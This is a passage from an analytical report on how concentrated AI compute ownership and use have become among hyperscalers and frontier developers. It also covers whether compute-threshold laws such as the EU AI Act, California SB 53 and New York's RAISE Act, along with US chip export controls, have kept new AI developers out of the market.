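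The share of AI compute held outside the hyperscalers has shrunk, but the amount has grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of sold AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. The 29% outside the hyperscalers came to nearly 6 million, not much less than the whole world's stock a year earlier.

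Epoch AI's estimates start with the chip makers' accounts. Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI, but doesn't consistently disclose how many of each chip it sold. Epoch AI uses what Nvidia tells investors to split the revenue between chip types, then divides each type's revenue by its price. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Finally, it allocates the chips to owners using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centres.

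This method has several gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not the ones Meta designs for itself. It doesn't subtract retired chips, and it counts delivered chips that nobody has switched on. Real performance can also differ from a chip's theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that some data centres credited to a technology company partly belong to outside investors.

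The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably matters little. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which is at most about half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Compute rented abroad is harder to judge because it is counted under the cloud company that owns it. China's own chips haven't closed the gap either. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

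Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

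Google's quarter of the world's compute contributes about 625 points, and Meta's share of between 11% and 12% contributes about 130. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have about 34.5%. If those three have equal shares, the five hyperscalers score about 1,150 in total. If one of the three has as much as Google and the other two split the rest equally, the total is about 1,430. Smaller owners would add a little to either total. The concentration of ownership is therefore probably below the official threshold but moving towards it. If the five had owned compute in the same proportions in early 2024, the rise in their combined share from 63% to 71% would have raised their total score by 27%.

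### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts all the compute that five American developers use for research, training and inference. It doesn't yet cover Chinese developers. The figures are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Developer | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103,000 | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
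| Google DeepMind | No estimate | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
| Anthropic | No estimate | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | No estimate | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No estimate | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |
| All five | | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 |

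Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that power by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold. SpaceX, as a listed company, has described its data centres in its filings.

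The 2025 figure for Anthropic rests mainly on an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. A rival's guess is poor evidence, but the data centres suggest it is roughly right. Two Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

DeepMind's figure depends on how Google divides its chips internally, which Google mostly doesn't disclose. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that 69% of them, or about 3.4 million, were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half its machine learning compute goes to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, since businesses buy access to Gemini through Google's cloud, and 57% of the other half. On those guesses,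 DeepMind used 46% of the running total, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. If the shares were 20% and 40% instead, DeepMind would have about a million and would rank below Anthropic.

Meta's figure has the same weakness, because the chips that could train a new model are also used to select posts and advertisements for Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab had about half of these chips and calls the assumption "vibe-sy".

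The only estimate for 2023 covers OpenAI, so nobody can calculate how concentrated compute use was that year. Anthropic's compute bill of $433 million would have rented about 16,000 H100s for twelve months at that year's price of roughly $3 an hour each. OpenAI had more than six times as many by December. Comparing a year's average with a year-end total exaggerates the difference. Even so, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic had shrunk to less than twofold by the end of 2024 and to about one and a half times by the end of 2025.

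### The same figures in two markets

Among the five developers alone, the HHI for December 2025 is

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

This is the score that 4.5 firms of equal size would have. The figure for December 2024 is about 2,195, so by this measure concentration hardly changed in a year when each of the five at least tripled its compute.

A change of 25 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If DeepMind was at the top of its range in 2025 and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, the HHI was about 2,810. If the five were as close to equal as their ranges allow, it was about 2,060. The errors are unlikely to line up to produce either extreme, but moving DeepMind alone to the top of its range gives 2,450.

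We also can't judge from the score whether AI compute is highly concentrated. Five firms always score at least 2,000, even with equal shares, so any market defined as five developers exceeds the official threshold. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents. If ten developers shared those equally and we added them to the five, the HHI would fall to about 1,660. That overstates the effect, because Chinese companies use many of their chips for other things, but a reasonable change to the list of firms is enough to bring the score below the threshold.

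Market share can also be measured against all the AI compute in the world. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. OpenAI's share of those 16 million is 10.9%, instead of 28.4%. If the running stock tripled in 2025, as the total sold did, it was about 5.3 million a year earlier.

| Measure | December 2024 | December 2025 |
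|---|---|---|
| HHI among the five developers | 2,195 | 2,220 |
| The five developers' share of world compute | 27% | 38% |
| Points the five add to a worldwide HHI | 166 | 325 |
| xAI's share of the five developers' compute | 14% | 10% |
| xAI's share of world compute | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Concentration in this market is low but rising quickly. The five contribute only 325 points to the worldwide HHI, which would be about 710 even if all other compute belonged to users as large as Meta's lab. Their contribution nearly doubled in a year. xAI, the only entrant among the five, kept its share of the world's compute but fell much further behind the leaders.

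A longer installation delay would change the level more than the trend. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The five developers had 51% of them and added about 580 points.

The rise from 27% to 38% would disappear if DeepMind's and Meta's compute had both been at the top of their estimated ranges in 2024 and at the medians in 2025. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI made similar guesses about the two companies' internal divisions in both years, so an error in one year should mostly recur in the next. Even without DeepMind and Meta, the share rose, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together going from about 15% of the world's running compute to 22%.

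The right market to measure depends on whether a developer can get chips that are now used for something else. Over a few years it largely can, because cloud companies can let contracts expire and rent the same chips to whoever pays most. The world market is therefore the better guide to what an entrant can buy over that period. Over a few months, most chips are already under contract, and a developer competes for those that are free.

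Another reason not to take either score too literally is that antitrust authorities designed the HHI for sellers, who might raise prices if there are few of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are buyers of compute. A buyer with a large share can outbid others or reserve capacity before it is built, but unlike the hyperscalers, it can't charge an entrant more for chips.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining

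OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales and funding have grown faster than the budgets of the companies that build data centres. These companies, known as hyperscalers, have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Together with falling chip prices, this supported a tripling of the world's compute in 2025. OpenAI tripled the electrical power of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and newer chips do more work per watt, so its compute roughly quadrupled each year. Anthropic started with less compute but seems to have increased it even faster.

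OpenAI has forecast internally that its computing capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, as a supplier.

The evidence for past gains is weaker than the growth rates suggest. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's reported spending on cloud services. That method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the estimate based on power, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 based on power. By the spending-based estimates, OpenAI's compute grew a little over threefold in 2025, and its share of the world total rose by less than one percentage point.

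Epoch AI based its 2024 figure for Anthropic on spending and its 2025 figure on power, and this change of method could account for some of the growth. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which would suggest about 730,000 H100-equivalents, not 1.19 million. However, the two Amazon sites alone may have supplied nearly that many, so the higher figure is more believable.

Epoch AI illustrates where such growth could lead. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

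20% × (4/3)^t

Epoch AI says the share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The arithmetic is right, since the share would be 41% after two and a half years, pass 80% after 4.8 years and reach 84% after five. Two equal firms with 84% between them would add about 3,550 points to a worldwide HHI, compared with the 174 that OpenAI and Anthropic added at the end of 2025.

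The same formula passes 100% after about five years and seven months, so the growth rates can't last. Even before then, everyone else would have to nearly stop growing. The rest of the world's compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28% in the fifth, while the world total tripled each year. The rest of the world includes Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, as well as everyone who uses AI chips to recommend videos or design drugs.

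The numbers work well as what Epoch AI calls a "naïve illustration" of how soon the leaders could run out of room to grow. Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as chip factories and power stations do. Quadrupling compute every year would then require more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. More likely, the leaders' growth will slow first and their share will level off somewhere below 80%.

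### What has happened in 2026

The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If OpenAI's compute triples in 2026 and Anthropic's quadruples, in line with their spending, their combined share of the world total will rise from 18% to 24%, almost exactly the same pace as in the illustration.

But a dollar may buy less compute than it did. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Long contracts protect the two companies from much of the increase, so their share should still rise, though it would not if they paid 30% more for everything. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. With more efficient chips, that could quadruple their compute again and take their share to 28%.

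The higher prices are more worrying for entrants, who have fewer long contracts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the number of tokens the world could serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If demand keeps outgrowing supply, entrants will be looking for chips when the leaders are already short of them.

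SpaceX's leases show how quickly the use of compute can become more concentrated even when ownership does not change. If 280,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 1, were moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the figures for the end of 2025, the HHI among the five developers would rise from 2,220 to about 2,350, five times the change in the whole of 2025. Google's lease covers roughly another 280,000. Reflection AI rents a smaller amount for $150 million a month, which at the price Google pays would cover about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

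SpaceX has been adding compute at the same time, so its own developers may not have lost any in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 reached 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, and that about 1.1 million of these remained available to SpaceXAI after the first lease, nearly twice what it had six months earlier.

Ownership of compute could become more or less concentrated. The five hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. But by June their spending was on course to exceed, in the third quarter, the cash their businesses generate, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further growth at that pace will depend on borrowing or reserves.

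Some AI developers that rent compute from the hyperscalers want to own it. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Anthropic had planned to buy a large number of TPUs during the year. If it keeps buying them, the hyperscalers' share of compute ownership could fall while the leading developers' share of use rises, and either measure alone would be misleading.

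### Counting the developers near the top

Vipra and Korinek's forecast was about models rather than chips, and a dated ranking of models can test it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model using at least four benchmark results. At the frontier's recent pace, a 7-point gap equals about six months and a 14-point gap about a year. The table counts the developers, including the leader, whose best model so far was within a given distance of the top score. The scores were collected by Epoch AI on 1 September 2026.

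| Date | Top model | Within 3 points | Within 7 points | Within 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| End of 2024 | o1 (143) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155) | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162) | 2 | 6 | 10 |

So far the forecast of a few leaders with a crowd behind them has held. One or two developers have been at the very top on each date, and between eight and ten have been within 14 points of them. (At the end of 2023 that was a longer lag, because the best scores were rising by only about 6 points a year.)

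The middle column is the least reliable one because a single release can transform it, so it is weaker evidence that the field is opening than it appears. In August 2026, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI were all within 7 points of the two leaders. But five developers were also within 7 points of the top on 16 December 2024. OpenAI released o1 the next day, and by the end of the month it was the only developer in that range.

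The August count made followers look closer to the frontier than they were, because no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for two months. Epoch AI's trend line put the frontier at 164.5 by then, and only Anthropic and OpenAI were within 7 points of it. The same two companies topped the index again in November, with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the group of six had probably shrunk by then. Epoch AI also warns that its index may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily for benchmarks.

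The wider group of competitive developers has changed much more than the leaders. Of the eight developers within 14 points at the end of 2023, Mistral, 01.AI and Stability AI had dropped out by August 2026, while xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines had joined. Eighteen models have set a new record on the index, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google two. xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025. OpenAI held first place for about 82% of the days between GPT-4's release and the middle of August 2026. Treating each developer's share of days in first place as its market share gives an HHI of about 6,900, far higher than any for compute.

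Looking only at first place excludes even a model that trails by half a point. Still, this measure points in the opposite direction from the large number of followers in the same market.

Compute matches capability well among the top three developers but poorly among the rest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led the index, in the same order as in Epoch AI's estimates of compute. Meta ranked fourth in compute, with about a million H100-equivalents, but its best model scored 133, 22 points below the leader. DeepSeek and Moonshot both scored 146, although all the companies in China together owned only about as much compute as Meta's lab used.

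Meta's case shows that a developer's chips are an unreliable guide to its prospects. But Meta spent heavily on hiring and recovered, reaching 155 by August 2026, level with DeepSeek. Unlike most entrants, a company with that much compute can survive a bad year.

### What is left for entrants

The HHI is a poor measure of entrenchment, because it could stay at 2,220 while the same five firms increased their lead over everyone else. It is more useful to track how much compute the best-supplied entrants have relative to the leaders. By that measure, entrants fell further behind in 2025. xAI went from having a little over half as much compute as OpenAI to about a third as much.

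By the earlier estimates, the supply of compute outside the leading five grew from 3.9 million H100-equivalents to 9.9 million in 2025, so an entrant that needed a fixed number of chips had far more to choose from. But an entrant that wants to stay a fixed distance behind the leaders needs more compute each year. A tenth of OpenAI's compute was 1% of that outside supply at the end of 2024 and 1.8% a year later. In Epoch AI's five-year illustration, if the two leaders were equal in size, a tenth of one leader's compute would be more than a quarter of all the compute that neither leader used. At that point, even the cheap strategy of following at a distance would be open to only two or three companies.

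Total use may overstate the leaders' advantage, though, because it includes chips used to serve customers. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about 74% of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud services that year. In 2025 the share was about half. Applying those percentages to the year-end totals gives roughly 285,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2024 and 870,000 a year later. OpenAI's R&D compute therefore roughly tripled, as did the world's total compute. OpenAI's share of the world's compute rose by more than three percentage points in 2025, and by this rough calculation nearly all of the increase went to inference.

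If that is right, the leaders' growing share mostly reflected their success with customers and had not yet made their research harder to match. It could do so later, because inference revenue funds future research and a company can move chips from inference to training when a big run needs them.

A few annual disclosures would settle most of this uncertainty. Each developer could publish the power of the data centres it uses at the end of the year, as OpenAI already has, along with the types of chip and the share of compute that goes to R&D. For Google and Meta, the most important figure is the share of the company's compute that goes to its AI lab. Estimates for DeepMind in 2025 range from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which could put Google either clearly ahead of OpenAI or well behind it. The leading Chinese developers would have to include the compute they rent abroad.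 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are the most likely to have more compute than outsiders think, and they have the strongest reasons not to disclose it while the United States is trying to limit their supply.

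## Whether compute rules have kept entrants out

Laws that attach duties to models above a compute threshold let a developer use as much compute as it can pay for. American export controls on AI chips can limit a developer's compute even when it has the money, so they are the better test of whether law can hold back a well-funded entrant.

### The thresholds

The European Union set the lowest threshold. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", as Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). The developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't belong there.

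President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3. By Epoch AI's estimate, it was the first model from an entrant to clearly exceed the threshold.

Three states have since adopted the 10^26 figure. California came first with SB 53, a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

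| Law | Threshold | In force | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report large training runs and safety tests | None in the order |
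| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Similar to New York, with a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

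SB 53's revenue test matters a good deal to entrants because developers below the threshold have fewer duties. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering things like its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly update the state on risks from using their models internally.

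The fines listed for the three states apply only to large frontier developers. A startup that trains a very large model before it has many customers still has duties in California, but the state can't fine it under SB 53 for neglecting them. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but this rule also helps small companies at the frontier.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment replaced that test with California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

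A rule based on training costs can cover a well-funded startup with no customers, while a rule based on revenue exempts it. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing, could spend more than $100 million on training long before it earned $500 million.

The original act also had a $5 million compute-cost test, apparently for models distilled from frontier ones. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, so the test could have applied to models that were quite cheap to train. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such test.

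Illinois went further than the other states by requiring the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, gives a newly large developer at least 90 days to hire an auditor (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard.

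Congress hasn't replaced the state AI laws. In June 2026, a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden them for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), but House Democrats rejected it within hours. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) said it could become the first comprehensive federal framework. In December, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still described a federal standard as something the midterm elections could bring.

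### Which entrants the laws cover

The table uses the compute estimates from earlier sections. Several are rough, and the figures for DeepSeek, Mistral and Thinking Machines cover only the main training run.

| Developer | Founded | Largest run with an estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
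| Mistral | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 (Large 4) | Probably | No | Possibly in 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Inkling) | Probably | No | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 9.7 × 10^24 (V4-Pro) | Borderline | No | Unknown |
| Moonshot | 2023 | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | Unclear for K3 | Unclear for K3 | Unknown |

xAI is the only entrant that clearly meets every test. It would meet the revenue test even without SpaceX, because its AI services and infrastructure alone brought in $1.36 billion in 2025. The definition of an affiliate depends on control, so a minority investment from Nvidia doesn't make a startup "large", but a takeover by a big company would.

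The other entrants fall on both sides of the European compute threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is 3% below it, a gap well within the method's margin of error, and post-training probably brought the model's total above the threshold.

If developers were shrinking their training runs to avoid the duties, we should see many models just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above it. V4-Pro is estimated to fall just below that threshold, and Inkling and Large 4 above it. These three rough estimates show no sign of avoidance, but they can't rule it out.

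xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started before Biden's order, so their founders can't have been responding to a threshold. Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines started after the EU had agreed on its own, in December 2023, and investors gave them billions of dollars anyway. All three are American, however. A European founder who gave up would be better evidence of deterrence, and that founder wouldn't be in the table.

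### What compliance costs

Good estimates of the cost of complying with compute rules are scarce. The European Commission published one in 2021 for a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. That percentage doesn't apply to large models, because a safety plan for a $2 billion model needn't cost a hundred times as much as one for a $20 million model.

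A generous guess is still useful for comparison. Suppose a developer employs ten people on compliance at $400,000 each and spends $3 million on outside tests and audits and $1 million on lawyers. The total is $8 million a year:

- This is 36% of the estimated $22 million cost of V4-Pro's final training run.
- It is 3% to 8% of the $100 million to $230 million that the whole V4-Pro programme may have cost in compute.
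- It is 0.06% of the AI unit's capital spending at SpaceX in 2025.

The first percentage is high, but the state laws don't cover a model of that size. At the prices assumed for V4-Pro, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. If the final run uses between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute, the developer is spending roughly $1 billion or more on that compute. In this example, the compliance programme would cost such a developer at most 1.6% of its revenue if that revenue were $500 million.

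New York and Illinois also make large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. In New York, a developer that never files pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about what Google pays to rent SpaceX's chips for seventeen minutes. The regulator can charge other penalties as well, but the daily fine is too small to make a developer abandon a frontier model.

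Delaying a release could cost a developer more than any of these requirements, but neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law makes developers wait for permission. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model, and the Illinois auditor checks compliance once a year instead of approving each release.

Europe's fines are harder on small companies. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A startup with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. That might well worry an investor, even if the Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine that large.

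### Mistral and xAI in Europe

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Mistral signed the whole code. A week earlier, its chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years, and in 2023 the company had lobbied against binding rules for models like its own. It evidently expected some burden, but the Act did not deter the investors who pay for its chips. By two months after the duties began, Mistral had raised €1.7 billion, and it raised another €3 billion a year later.

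xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It therefore accepted the chapter written for the largest models and rejected the ones that also apply to smaller developers. In December 2025 it sued California, but over a law on disclosing training data, not over SB 53. Musk had even supported the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

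These cases fit poorly with the argument that leaders welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Meta, which has far more money than Mistral, refused to sign any of the European code. Musk has worried about AI for years, so his support for a safety bill may be weak evidence of what a typical entrant wants. Still, copyright and data caused both companies more trouble with regulators than compute did.

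### How capable models stay below the line

A threshold on training compute misses a developer that makes its models more capable in other ways. Caputo warned in early 2025 that reasoning models could fall outside rules based on such a threshold, because they improve their answers by doing more computation when someone uses them.

Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, however much it improves the answers. For DeepSeek's R1, this omission can be large. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, at two FLOP each, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Roughly 5 billion such answers take as much compute as training the model did.

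The state laws fix part of the problem by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by stopping the original run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and using the rest of its compute to teach the model to reason. But the laws still don't count the compute used to answer users' questions.

Distillation creates a larger loophole because, when a developer trains on a stronger model's answers, the state laws count the compute used to train the new model but not the leader's. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, a follower could match it a year later with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If distillation and copying reduced that by a further factor of two to four, the range that fits the observed lags, the follower would need 0.8 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is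 far below the American threshold and close to the European one.

The compute thresholds favour followers, which makes entry easier. A leader has duties when it releases a model with a new ability, but a developer with less compute can release a model with much the same ability a year later with fewer duties or none. This may be a poor way to control dangerous models.

The advantage will shrink as chips get cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also forecast that a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

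A training run at California's threshold now costs $225 million. At the rate of price decline used earlier, it will cost about $55 million in five years, though most startups that could then afford it would still fall below the revenue test. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions to keep up with the frontier, but its recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

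### Export controls

Export controls limit compute directly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a plan to ration chips for most of the world. The plan set no limits for close allies, including France, so it would not have restricted Mistral. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

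The controls didn't stop Chinese founders from starting companies. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek after the first restrictions, and Moonshot started the same year. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, which barred American suppliers from selling to it without a licence. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later and released GLM-5 the month after that.

But the controls did restrict which chips developers could buy, even when they had the money. In the remark quoted earlier, Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, blamed bans on chip shipments, not a lack of funds. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that a leaked transcript of his comments describes DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in detail. The newsletter also examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter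 model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware can handle a large training run, though perhaps not cheaply.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Much of the argument about the controls depends on how far Chinese chips can replace American ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate how much computing hardware each building could run, based on how much heat its cooling equipment could remove. They excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers. The remaining four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of hardware. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that three were in use.

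Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C has about 76% of the peak speed of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 (3% to 12% across the range), and less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2023.

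The site is likely to stay far behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed it.

Horinger also gets less computing from its electricity. The operating buildings use 170 megawatts and provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 920 for OpenAI at the end of 2025. China has abundant energy, so a developer there may be able to tolerate this inefficiency, but it needs more buildings and cooling for the same amount of computing.

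Horinger could still train a much larger model than any the Chinese entrants are known to have trained. At 30% utilisation, it could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, roughly 19 times the estimate for V4-Pro. But Huawei's customers probably share the site, and a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. The obstacle for an entrant is therefore more likely to be getting sole use of a site for three months than finding one large enough in China.

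Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers in China will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

Huawei won't soon make enough chips to cover the shortage. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that it will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. One constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but would still produce only a ninth as much compute.

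### Whether the controls slowed the Chinese entrants

One argument that compute rules have kept entrants out is that relaxing them would greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would equal three million H100s by that measure, three times what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

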